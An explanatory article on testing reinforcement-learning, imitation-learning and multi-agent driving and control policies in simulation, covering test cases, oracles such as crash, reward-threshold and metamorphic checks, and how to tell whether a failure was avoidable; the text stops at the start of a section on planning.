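# Testing multi-agent reinforcement learning and imitation-learning driving systems for failures

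## Learned policies and what it means to test them

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training, on data or by trial and error, whereas an engineer writes the instructions in an ordinary control program. The policy is usually a neural network, and such networks can drive cars, advise aircraft on avoiding each other and move robots. Nobody can tell whether a neural network is safe by reading it line by line, so researchers let the policy act in a simulation and look for collisions, falls and other failures. This practice is young and uses methods from software testing. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies from 2013 to May 2025, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024.

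### A decision at every step

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, after the policy acts. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

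*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes an episode that shows these parts at work in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At time zero a car stands still among other vehicles, touching nothing. The state includes the positions, headings and speeds of all the vehicles, but the policy, a neural network, receives only the image from the car's camera. This image is its observation, the term that *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses for the part of the state that reaches the policy. The network uses the image to compute an action, which consists of a steering command and an acceleration. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by a tenth of a second and returns a new image and a reward. The reward is positive for progress along the route and negative for a collision, running a red light or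 speeding. The network then computes its next action from the new image, and the cycle repeats. In this run it kept accelerating without changing the steering, and the car hit a fence after five seconds and about fifty decisions, although it could have turned left or reversed.

An episode's cumulative reward is the sum of its rewards. Training normally uses a discounted version, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a penalty far in the future counts less than the same penalty at the next step.

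### Four ways to obtain a policy

A supervised network learns from labelled examples, which pair each situation with the right action, and uses no reward. The method assumes that the right action depends only on the present state. NVIDIA has trained lane-following networks this way.

Deep reinforcement learning needs no labels. The network acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to increase the cumulative reward. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that each action gets only a score and is never marked right or wrong. In Q-learning, a common variety, the network estimates how much reward will follow each available action (the Q-value), and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Training can be slow. The CARLA policy that hit the fence took 57 days to train. The designer also has to write the reward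 function, and Gross and colleagues observe that reward functions rarely capture every safety requirement.

Imitation learning suits tasks that an expert can demonstrate more easily than a designer can score. The learner gets no reward, only the expert's trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It either copies the expert's choices or infers a reward that would explain them. Waymo has used recordings of human drivers for imitation learning. The method overlaps with supervised learning. For example, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, studied steering networks of a kind that learns from dashboard images labelled with a human driver's steering angle. A known weakness of copying is that small errors can carry the car into situations that no expert demonstrated.

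Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several policies that act in the same world at once, so each agent's next state and reward depend on what all of them do. Agents may compete or cooperate. Cooperating agents can share one reward, which encourages coordination but makes it hard to tell whose action earned it. They can also have local rewards, which are easier to learn from but may conflict with the common goal.

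Testers can use a reward to guide their tests even if the policy wasn't trained on one, because a simulator can compute a reward for any episode. Pang and colleagues used cumulative reward to guide their tests of all their policies, including one trained by supervised learning and one trained by imitation learning.

### The environments that recur

Those five policies run in four environments that later work has reused. Two of them drive in CARLA. One is a reinforcement-learning policy that had won the camera-only track of the CARLA competition, and the other is an imitation-learning policy that ranked first on the public leaderboard at the time.

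ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The original version looks up its advice in a large table. The version under test replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, trained by supervised learning, which need much less memory. The networks take in the positions and speeds of the aircraft and output one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

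Cooperative Navigation, also known as Coop Navi or Simple Spread, is a game for multi-agent reinforcement learning that has no vehicles. Three agents must spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the version Gross and colleagues describe, all agents share a penalty that grows with the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, and an agent that collides loses an additional point.

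In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with four joints walks over grass, steps, pits and stumps. A policy trained by reinforcement learning takes 24 numbers describing the robot's body and the ground ahead, and sets the speed of the joints.

Much of the field works on easier problems than these. In a tally that Lin and colleagues reproduce from an earlier review, twelve papers tested policies on Cart Pole, which involves keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, and four used CARLA. Sunba and colleagues list reliance on simple tasks as one of the field's main weaknesses and find that most of the research focuses on single agents.

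### The parts of a test

An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state. According to *DreamTest* (2026), a study of more efficient ways to search for failures, an episode ends when the policy completes its task, a failure occurs or time runs out. The test case is the starting state, or more broadly the configuration of the environment. Lin and colleagues warn against confusing the test case with the input to the network. In CARLA, a single test case leads to a sequence of a hundred or more camera images, each a separate input to the network.

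The oracle is the rule that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, put the arrangement in symbols. A test case x is a pair (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every random event in the simulator. Running policy π from x yields a trajectory exec(x, π), the full record of states, actions and rewards. A testing criterion TC turns that record into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure:

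O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

The verdict therefore applies to a particular test case and policy, and another policy may pass the same test. The key is needed because, in a random simulator, a policy can fail on one run and pass on the next from the same start. Not every simulator offers such a key. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, repeated the experiments of Pang and colleagues and knew of no way to fix which direction CARLA's other vehicles take at a junction.

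The test budget is the limit on testing, measured in hours or episodes. Pang and colleagues allowed 12 hours per policy. Mazouni and Gotlieb allowed 5,000 tests in their re-implementation, because a budget in hours makes the result depend on the machine.

Testers also differ in how much of a system they can inspect. Black-box access lets them observe only states and rewards, while white-box access also lets them read the network's internal values. Gross and colleagues need white-box access because their method compares the Q-values of cooperating agents. This requirement is reasonable for developers testing their own system, but it rules out third-party agents that expose only their actions.

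The simplest method is random testing, which draws starting states independently at random and runs the policy from each. It is the baseline for all other methods. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) described it as standard practice at the time but objected that it seldom exposes failures. This is a problem when testing a good policy, which rarely fails. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft from four million evenly spaced starting conditions, and it failed in about 0.5% of them. At that rate, random testing needs about 200 episodes on average to find each failure, which takes little time in a fast game but a long time in a driving simulator. When Pang and colleagues sampled starting states for their reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA, they found one crash in two hours.

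Fuzzing also begins with random starting states, but it keeps the promising ones, alters them slightly and runs the altered versions, repeating the process many times. Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. A fitness function scores how close a test case came to a failure, and a search algorithm looks for the test case with the highest score. Gross and colleagues use the negative of the cumulative reward as the fitness function, so the episode with the lowest reward gets the highest score. They search with a genetic algorithm, which crosses the two best test cases of each generation and mutates the offspring. The two approaches overlap, because a fuzzer that keeps whatever lowers the reward is already doing a crude search.

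### Why a policy is harder to test than an image classifier

Many techniques for testing neural networks were developed for image classifiers. Each test is a single image. The tester adds rain or changes some pixels and checks whether the label changes. The classifier's output does not affect the next image.

A driving policy's output affects its next input. If the car steers slightly too far, the next camera image shows the road from a slightly different angle, and the policy makes its next decision from that image. A closed-loop test includes this feedback. An offline, or open-loop, test feeds the network a fixed sequence of images and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Ul Haq and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three steering networks from a public competition. Offline, they measured the average gap between the network's steering angle and the correct angle. In the closed-loop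 test, they let the network drive in a commercial simulator. Many of the closed-loop safety violations had no corresponding large offline error, because small errors had accumulated over time. Large offline errors always coincided with severe violations. The team then looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace simulation, and found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

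Pang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors, forcing their reinforcement-learning driver to steer hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames, over 1,000 runs of 100 frames each. With one forced frame per run, there were no collisions. With half the frames forced, 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision. This is consistent with the finding that large offline errors always ended badly, because offline error is averaged over a whole sequence. A large average means that the network is persistently wrong, while one wild frame hardly changes the average and the car recovers from it. The size of an error in a single frame is therefore a poor guide to how the episode ends, and the tester has to run the episode to find out.

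That takes time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours of simulation to run 700-odd scenarios, about half an hour each. For each environment, the table compares the number of altered starting states that Pang and colleagues ran in 12 hours with the size of the space they were searching, which Mazouni and Gotlieb report.

| Environment | Kind of policy | Steps per episode | Numbers that define a test case | Altered starting states run in 12 hours |
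|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Reinforcement learning | 100 | 406 | 3,477 |
| CARLA | Imitation | 200 | 406 | 3,167 |
| ACAS Xu | Supervised | 100 | 4 | 161,543 |
| Coop Navi | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 100 | 12 | 531,200 |
| BipedalWalker | Reinforcement learning | 300 | 15 | 6,602 |

The Coop Navi count is probably inflated. Mazouni and Gotlieb found a bug that reused the final states of episodes as starting states, which led to very short runs. After the bug was fixed, the count fell by more than half. The driving rows show only about 3,000 tests from half a day of computing, which is very few for a space of 406 dimensions.

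Tests of a driving policy must also keep each episode coherent. The images in a classifier's test set are independent, so a tester can alter any of them, but the frames of an episode follow from each other. If a tester moves a truck ten metres in frame 40, the truck jumps from its position in frame 39, which no real truck would do. A crash that follows gives little evidence of how the policy would drive on a real road.

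### Altering only the starting state

Many testers therefore alter only the starting state. Pang and colleagues rearrange the vehicles at time zero, and Lin and colleagues change nothing after the first action, to keep the scenario authentic. The simulator's own rules then determine every later frame. Checking is also easier because there is only one state to validate, and CARLA itself rejects impossible placements.

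Choosing only the starting state limits which failures a tester can find. In a deterministic simulator, that state determines the whole episode, so the tester sees only the situations the policy reaches from a permitted start. A tyre bursting in the sixth second or a camera fogging over halfway through will never occur unless the simulator already provides for it. Pang and colleagues concede that their method may miss bugs for this reason, and they leave the realistic alteration of whole paths to future work. Their CARLA set-up is narrower still, because it guarantees that the other vehicles will not cause a crash and so never tests the policy against a reckless driver.

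How much this matters depends on what the tester counts as part of the start. In BipedalWalker, the test case is the sequence of ground the robot will meet, so a tester can put a stump far down the track without intervening in any frame in between. Coin Collector, a grid game in which agents gather coins together, is at the other extreme. Gross and colleagues found that for separately trained agents, the starting state had only a weak influence on the outcome, and choosing starting states by their method brought almost no improvement.

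One way past the limit is to disturb a policy's observations or actions mid-episode, as work on adversarial robustness does, but that measures how agents perform under interference, and Gross and colleagues want to know whether they fail without it. Another is to start from any state the simulator can load, including one from the middle of a drive, which Betten and colleagues' definition permits. This keeps the frames coherent, but the tester then has to show that failure was not already unavoidable when the policy took over.

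## What counts as a failure

An oracle is the criterion for whether an episode passes or fails, and researchers disagree about which one to use. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists written safety properties, consistency checks on a network's outputs, and comparisons between several networks. Work on reinforcement learning also uses the reward as an oracle. An episode can pass under one oracle and fail under another, so a failure count is hard to interpret without knowing which oracle was used.

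### Outputs that change when they should not

Testers of image networks rarely have the correct answer for every new image, which software engineers call the oracle problem. A common workaround is to check outputs against each other for inconsistencies.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares several networks built for the same task. If one network steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong. The program takes an ordinary image and alters it step by step until the networks disagree. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left for a photograph of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share. It also flags harmless disagreements, such as when two networks would pass the same obstacle on opposite sides.

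Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester writes a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should respond to a given change in the input. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials: whatever it returns for n, its answer for n + 1 should be n + 1 times as large. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, writes the general form as

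rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

If inputs x and y are related by rᵢ, program P's outputs for them must be related by rₒ. For a steering network, x might be a photograph and y the same photograph with rain added, and the two steering angles should be nearly equal. A correct program must satisfy the relation, but satisfying it does not prove the program correct, because a network that steers straight whatever the image shows would always pass.

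"Nearly equal" needs a number. *DeepTest* (2017) applied blur, fog, rain, small rotations and other changes to road images, ran three steering networks on them, and accepted an output if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a tolerance that the tester picks. With λ = 5, the test allows a network that is typically 2.5 degrees off on the originals to be off by up to √5 × 2.5, or about 5.6 degrees, on an altered image. It allows a network that is typically 5 degrees off to be off by about 11.2 degrees, so the test is easier for less accurate networks.

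The number of reported errors depended heavily on λ. For simple changes such as blur and brightness, with the other settings held fixed, *DeepTest* reported 23,391 errors at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Across all the changes, the total at λ = 5 was 6,339, of which 4,112 came from a single network in fog. The researchers inspected the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. Because they were looking at still images, they could tell whether a steering angle looked wrong for the picture but not whether the car would have come to harm.

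The forced-steering experiment by Pang and colleagues addresses that question. In one run, they changed the steering of their reinforcement-learning driver from almost straight (0.02) to a right turn (0.5) two seconds after the start, and the policy soon had the car driving normally again. Over the 1,000 ten-second runs with randomly forced frames, collisions became more common as the share of forced frames rose:

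| Share of frames forced | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

An oracle that rejected every sudden swerve would have rejected all the runs in the top row, though none ended in a collision. Pang and colleagues conclude that an oracle for a driving policy should check for concrete dangerous states. The experiment makes a convincing case against judging single frames.

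The experiment does not show that inconsistency is harmless. No collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 0.3% per run. At that rate, a car that made one such error every ten seconds would collide about once an hour. The forced frames were scattered at random, and a sound policy steered between them. A real inconsistency has a cause, such as fog or low sun, that can last for many frames in a row, but the experiment did not force unbroken stretches of frames. It covered one policy in one simulator, and it counted only collisions, so a car that swerved across the oncoming lane and came back would have passed.

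A consistency check can also miss small steering errors that add up, because a network that always steers slightly too far to the right is consistent but will still leave the road. Ul Haq and colleagues saw small errors add up in closed-loop tests, although they measured error against the correct angle, not inconsistency. In one of their scenarios, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. One network, Chauffeur, strayed by about a metre or more in 72 of 90 scenarios, and in 57 of those its average error was within the accepted limit.

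Inconsistency is still worth checking alongside other oracles. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) compared metamorphic relations with oracles that check whether a robot reached its goal, such as whether an object ended up inside a container. The goal checks caught unfinished tasks, while the metamorphic relations also exposed poor movement and unreliable handling of objects, which need not affect the final position. A substantial share of the failures was detected by only one of the two methods.

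### Crashes and other named events

Pang and colleagues count one bad event as a failure in each kind of environment. The event is a collision with another vehicle or a building in CARLA, a collision between aircraft in ACAS Xu, contact between two agents in Coop Navi, and the robot's head hitting the ground in BipedalWalker. These events are easy to check without choosing a tolerance. Users can substitute other events that come with a low reward, because the reward guides the search for failures.

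The forced-steering results count against this oracle too. With steering forced in half the frames, the car drove in a way that Pang and colleagues call unrealistic, yet 88.5% of the runs passed, so passing is weak evidence of good driving. Because the other vehicles in their CARLA tests never cause a crash, a car that stayed parked would pass every run.

In a less protected simulation, a crash oracle also reports failures in episodes where the policy did nothing wrong. If a truck runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the oracle records a failure, but whether the car's policy is at fault depends on whether a better policy could have got out of the way. The oracle also counts a scraped bumper the same as a head-on crash, as one failure.

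Some environments have no event that works as a definition of failure. Gross and colleagues tested cooperating agents in four games. Two of the games define no failure that ends an episode and always run to a time limit. The other two have failure conditions (in one, an episode ends when a character runs out of health or a zombie crosses the grid), but these were met in every episode the team recorded, so every test method would have had a failure rate of 100%. The team used the reward instead, which every environment provides and which also measures how bad an episode was.

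### A reward below a threshold

Under this oracle, an episode fails if its cumulative reward R is below a threshold θ. The tester first runs the policy from randomly chosen starting states and derives θ from the rewards. Gross and colleagues use two versions of the threshold. One is θ = μ − kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those rewards and k controls how severe a failure must be. The other sets θ at a low quantile, such as the reward that separates the worst 5% of episodes from the rest.

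The two can produce very different results. A hypothetical test runs three driving policies 100 times each. A safe run scores about 100 points and a crash about 0, with tiny differences so that no two scores are equal.

| Crashes in 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus 2 standard deviations | Failures by that threshold | Failures by the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 21.8 | 51.4 | 5 | 5 |
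| 10 | 90 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 70 | 45.8 | −21.7 | 0 | 5 |

When the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean, none of the episodes from the policy that crashes most often count as failures. Its crashes lower the mean and spread out the scores, which puts the threshold below the score for a crash. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the values in any distribution are k or more standard deviations below its mean, which is 20% for k = 2. This oracle therefore cannot reject more than a fifth of the episodes used to set the threshold, however badly the policy drives.

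Gross and colleagues judged failure against each policy's own usual performance, which may be poor. With k = 2, they found failure rates between 0 and 5.6% and concluded that the agents were strong and failures rare. In Speaker Listener, one of their games, an agent that can't move tells another which landmark to go to. The moving agent finished nearest to a wrong landmark in about two thirds of all episodes.

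The tester sets the threshold at the quantile that marks off the worst 5% of episodes from random testing, so random testing has a failure rate of 5% regardless of the policy, unless episodes tie at the threshold. In Coin Collector, many episodes earned exactly the threshold reward. Gross and colleagues counted them all as failures, which raised the rate for agents sharing one network to 8.6%.

A fixed baseline is useful for comparing test methods, which was Gross and colleagues' purpose. If 5% of random tests fail in every environment, a method whose tests fail 15% of the time has three times the baseline failure rate in any of them. But the baseline is useless for comparing policies. If a developer retrains a policy until it never crashes and then recalculates the threshold, the failure rate is still 5%, because the slowest safe drives now count as failures. The developer has to keep the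 old threshold to measure the improvement.

Judging failure by total reward misses harm that lowers the reward only slightly. In Simple Spread (Coop Navi), a collision loses one point, while the average episode totals about −57 when two agents share one network. Gross and colleagues checked 25,000 episodes with agents trained this way and found collisions in 22.1% of the episodes that failed on reward and 15.9% of those that passed. Since only about 5% failed, roughly 93% of the episodes with a collision passed. For agents trained with separate networks, the figure is about 90%. Pang and colleagues' oracle would have counted all of those episodes as failures.

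A reward threshold also marks some episodes as failures even though nothing went wrong. If the landmarks are far from the agents, the reward is low however well the agents play, and a car that meets four red lights earns less than one that meets none.

### A broken rule

A fourth kind of oracle checks the episode against written requirements. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) separates functional faults from reward faults. An episode has a functional fault if some state in it breaks a stated requirement, whatever the reward, as when a driverless car ignores a stop sign. It has a reward fault if the total reward is too low, as when the car reaches its destination an hour late.

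Earning a high reward and obeying traffic rules often conflict, because a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner. Adding a penalty to the reward does not always fix this. Suppose the reward deducts one point per second of travel and five points for running a stop sign, and a proper stop takes eight seconds. Running the sign then scores three points higher than stopping. An oracle based only on reward would rate the illegal drive higher, while one based on traffic rules would mark it as a failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues search only for functional faults, which they consider more critical.

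A tester has to state a traffic rule precisely before checking whether a car breaks it. "Stop at the stop sign" has to become something like "the car's speed must fall to zero within the last few metres before the line". A simulated car may creep at a centimetre per second and never reach exactly zero, so the tester also has to decide how slow counts as stopped. A speed limit set too low fails cars that any police officer would accept as stopped, while one set too high passes rolling stops.

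Ul Haq and colleagues set 2.5 degrees as the largest acceptable average steering error for lane keeping. On expert advice, they treated a car as safe if it stayed within about a metre of the centre of the lane, then worked out the steering error that would carry it that far. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h, the slowest normal driving speed, and a driver's reaction time of 2.7 seconds, which is a cautious figure. In that time the car covers 22.5 metres, and if it points 2.5 degrees off course, it ends up about a metre to one side. At 60 km/h, half that error would carry the car just as far to the side, so the limit is too lenient for a main road, though reasonable for a side street.

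Rules can cover single decisions as well as outcomes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* expresses expert knowledge as relations between an agent's states and its actions. Accelerating towards a stationary queue could break such a rule before any collision occurs.

A rule oracle detects only violations of the rules someone has written. In the running example that Zolfagharian and colleagues use, a car on a highway must not hit anything and earns reward for staying above 60 miles per hour. If it drives at 25 throughout, it breaks no requirement, and the failure shows up only in the reward. Rules without exceptions also produce false alarms, such as when a car rightly crosses a solid line to avoid a child.

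### Near misses and cars that never arrive

Some episodes are hard for several oracles at once. The table applies each oracle to three of them.

| Episode | Inconsistency | Crash | Reward threshold | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car passes a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare | Passes if the car does the same in every kind of weather | Passes | Passes unless the reward depends on distance | Fails if a rule sets a minimum gap |
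| The car never leaves its starting place | Passes | Passes | Fails if the policy normally earns reward for progress | Passes unless a rule sets a time limit |
| The car runs a stop sign on an empty road | Passes if the car always does so | Passes | Passes, perhaps with a higher score than a legal drive | Fails |

The near miss is the most worrying entry, because a slightly different start could have killed the cyclist. Recording the smallest distance to any other road user would capture near misses, and the tester could then decide what distance counts as a failure.

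Reward thresholds can give opposite results for a parked car, depending on how the definition of failure treats ties. Suppose the policy never moves from any starting state and always earns exactly zero. The standard deviation is then zero, so the threshold based on it equals the usual reward, and the quantile threshold is also zero. Every episode fails if rewards "at or below the threshold" count as failures, but none does if only rewards "below" it count. Taking the threshold from a different policy that does drive would avoid the problem.

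### A policy that fails on one run in ten

All these oracles judge a single run. A stochastic policy samples each action from the probabilities its network outputs, so runs from the same starting state can end differently even in a deterministic simulator. For such a policy, the useful quantity is the test case's failure probability, which the tester estimates by running the test case n times and dividing the number of failures by n.

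Suppose the true probability that a run from a given starting state fails is one in ten. Ten runs will then all pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about half an hour per scenario. At that rate, 29 runs take more than 14 hours for one starting state. Even 100 runs give only a rough estimate of the probability, with a standard error of three percentage points.

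The tester also needs a rule for deciding, from the failure probability, whether to reject a test case. One option is to reject it if any run fails, but the result then depends on the number of runs. A test case with a failure probability of 1% will probably pass ten runs and almost certainly fail at least one of a thousand. The alternative is to reject it when the estimated probability exceeds a stated limit. Someone must choose that limit, and one failure in ten may be tolerable for a robot that stumbles but not for a car that hits pedestrians.

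If a key fixes the random numbers in a run, including those the policy draws, running again with the same key will repeat a failure. But a pass with one key is only one of many possible runs.

Repeated runs can also distinguish policies that have the same overall failure rate. Suppose one policy always crashes from a tenth of starting states and never from the rest, while another crashes one time in ten from every starting state. Random testing finds a failure rate of 10% for both. If the tester reruns the failing test cases, the first policy crashes every time and the second only about one time in ten. A developer can then tell whether a policy has a weakness in particular situations, which they can look for, or is unreliable everywhere.

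Randomness also makes guided searches less reliable. The genetic algorithm that Gross and colleagues used changed only the agents' starting positions, and the game randomized everything else in each run. Starting positions accounted for 7.0% of the variation in reward in two-agent Simple Spread and 0.4% in the zombie game. The search kept the lowest-scoring runs, but their low scores were mostly due to bad luck.

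Averaging the rewards over several runs reduces the noise but can hide a failure. Nine runs that score 100 and one crash that scores 0 average 90, the same as ten runs that each score 90 without a crash. The tester should therefore apply the oracle to each run first and then count the failures. If the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling of actions, the nine safe runs also show that the crash was avoidable from that starting state.

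## When a failure is the policy's fault

If a policy crashes in one run out of ten from the same starting state, the other nine runs are evidence that the crash was avoidable. Most failures come without such evidence. When a car crashes in every run from some starting state, its policy may be bad, or the crash may have been unavoidable under any policy.

States from which a crash is unavoidable can be common. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, tested a policy that lands a spacecraft in a game called LunarLander, then ran a search on the states from which it had crashed. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a defect would have at least doubled the true number. The test states came from random walks through the game, so the policy could take over a lander already falling too fast to save.

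### The argument and its hard premise

Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only under conditions that amount to a short argument:

1. The starting state is valid, meaning that it could occur in the environment.
2. The starting state is solvable, meaning that some policy could avoid a crash from it.
3. The policy under test crashed from it.
4. Therefore the policy is at fault.

If "at fault" means that the policy did worse than it could have done, then a policy that crashes from a valid, solvable state is at fault. A simulator can check that the state is valid, and the oracle establishes that the policy crashed. Solvability is much harder to establish because it concerns every possible policy. The tester has no optimal policy to compare with, since a developer who had one would use it instead of the policy under test. The tester also can't try every sequence of actions. In ACAS Xu,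 five possible advisories at each of 100 steps give 5¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

In a deterministic simulator, a single safe run from a state proves that the state is solvable, regardless of who or what produced the run. A failed search for a safe run does not prove that the state is unsolvable unless the search was exhaustive. Many crashes will therefore remain undecided, and a tester should report them separately from those known to be avoidable.

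Chance complicates this. Pang and colleagues' definition refers to a single optimal sequence of states, which suits a deterministic simulator. Eniser and colleagues use probabilities instead. A state s is a bug in policy π if

P(π, s) > P*(s)

where P(π, s) is the probability that π fails from s, and P*(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If the best possible lander crashes 5% of the time in a storm and the tested one crashes 30% of the time, the tested policy is at fault. But nobody can say of a particular crash whether the best lander would have survived it.

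Both definitions blame the policy as a whole rather than a particular decision. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues explain why with a small example, adapted here to driving. A car is on a roundabout with two exits that both lead to its destination. Passing either exit is harmless because the other is just as good. A policy that always passes both exits never reaches the destination, even though none of its decisions is wrong by itself.

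### How MDPFuzz supports solvability

Pang and colleagues say that all their altered starting states are valid and solvable. Their grounds differ between environments.

| Environment | Checks and limits on the starting state | Grounds for believing that a safe run exists |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | The simulator rejects impossible placements, and the tested car starts at rest | Other vehicles will not cause a crash, so the car can simply stay still |
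| ACAS Xu | Both aircraft fly at less than 1,100 feet per second | The team gives its assurance that it used no unsolvable state |
| Coop Navi | The game's own validation accepts the state, and the agents start apart and at rest | The team says it confirmed that safe solutions exist |
| BipedalWalker | The ground is flat for the first 20 frames, with a flat piece between any two hurdles | The robot should have room to deal with each hurdle |

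The argument that the policy is at fault is strongest for CARLA, because a policy that never moved the car would avoid the crash. This depends on the guarantee about the other vehicles, which a tester could check by rerunning each crash with the car parked. Pang and colleagues found about 160 crashes per 12-hour session with their reinforcement-learning driver. Rerunning that many would take about half an hour at the pace of their other runs.

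The same reasoning applies to Coop Navi if the three agents start apart and at rest, since they will never touch if they stand still. But because of the bug that Mazouni and Gotlieb found, some episodes began where earlier ones had ended, so the agents may already have been moving or touching. Some of the reported Coop Navi crashes may therefore have been unavoidable.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so ACAS Xu needs a different argument. The speed limit keeps the starting states realistic but does not make them solvable. Two aircraft that start 1,000 feet apart and fly straight at each other, each at 1,000 feet per second, will meet in half a second. Pang and colleagues say they excluded such cases but do not describe a test for solvability.

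They do offer some indirect evidence. They labelled the frames leading up to crashes with actions that would have avoided the collision, retrained the networks on these and ordinary frames, and repeated the 12-hour search. The number of crashes fell from 139 to 29. Retraining cannot help in a state where a crash is unavoidable, so the drop suggests that most of the original crashes were avoidable. Running the retrained networks from the 139 original starting states would have been a more direct test, because each safe run would have shown that one of those crashes was avoidable.

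In BipedalWalker, the spacing rule makes it plausible that a given track is solvable. A tester could confirm this by finding any other policy that crosses the track without falling.

A car that avoids a crash by staying still shows only that the crash was avoidable. If the oracle also fails cars that never reach their destination, staying still is no longer a solution, and the tester must find a policy that gets there safely.

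### Comparing a state with a harder one

Eniser and colleagues devised a way to show, without finding a better policy, that a failure was avoidable. They compare the tested policy's performance from two states, s and t, where t is a relaxation of s, meaning that it is at least as easy. Formally, for any policy starting from s, there must be a policy starting from t that succeeds whenever the first one does under the same random events. If the tested policy does worse from t than from s, it is at fault on t.

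One of their test environments, Highway, is a game in which a car drives along a two-lane road and must reach the end without hitting anyone. Suppose the policy crashes in 10% of runs from a state s with three cars ahead. The tester removes one of these cars to get state t, and the policy crashes in 30% of runs from there. The best possible policy fails at most 10% of the time on s, since the tested policy already does that well. It also fails at most 10% of the time on t, where it could make the same moves as on s. The tested policy's failure rate on t is therefore at least 20 percentage points higher than necessary. In symbols,

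P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

The last step is valid only if t is easier. In Highway, the other cars keep to their lanes at constant speed, so removing one doesn't affect the rest. In a simulator with more lifelike traffic, removing a slow lorry might let the car behind it speed up and cut in, which could make the "easier" state more dangerous. Eniser and colleagues also made LunarLander easier by lowering the ground, which gives the lander more time, and BipedalWalker easier by smoothing the terrain. It seems reasonable that smoother ground is easier for a robot, but this doesn't follow from the rules of the game the way it does for removing a car in Highway.

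The tester takes a state on which the policy failed and makes it slightly harder, for instance by adding a car at a safe distance. If the policy succeeds on the harder version, the original failure was avoidable. Eniser and colleagues tried up to 500 harder versions of each state, each with only one change, because a policy that failed on the original is unlikely to succeed on a much harder one.

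One form of the method fixed the simulator's random events, so that each state led to a single run. The other estimated failure probabilities from 50 runs per state. In Highway, the team could compute the exact answer, so they could measure how many faults each form missed.

| In Highway, average at the end of testing | Found by comparison with harder states | Actually present |
|---|---|---|
| Faults under fixed random events | 71.2 | 79.8 |
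| Faults in failure probability | 553.2 | 588.7 |

The method found 89% of the faults under fixed random events and 94% of the faults in failure probability. The numbers in the second row are far larger because they include states where the policy survived only under the one set of random events the tester chose. A simpler oracle, which reported a fault when the policy chose a different action in the easier state, found only 40.3 of the 79.8 faults. This is further evidence against relying on inconsistency, since a policy can choose the same first action in both states and make a mistake later.

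The probability estimates have a weakness that the counts in Highway do not show. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time on t, which is the best any policy could do, and 20% of the time on every harder version. If 5 of the 50 runs on t fail, a harder version will show 4 or fewer failures about 2% of the time by chance. In 500 attempts, this is almost certain to happen at least once, and the tester will wrongly blame the policy. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work. Until those are available, testers should use fresh runs to repeat any comparison that suggests a fault.

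### Finding a better plan

Steinmetz and colleagues approach the problem from AI planning, which computes sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Deciding whether a policy could have done better is at least as hard as planning, and people train policies mostly for problems where planning is too slow. The team therefore asked whether estimates could replace an exact answer.

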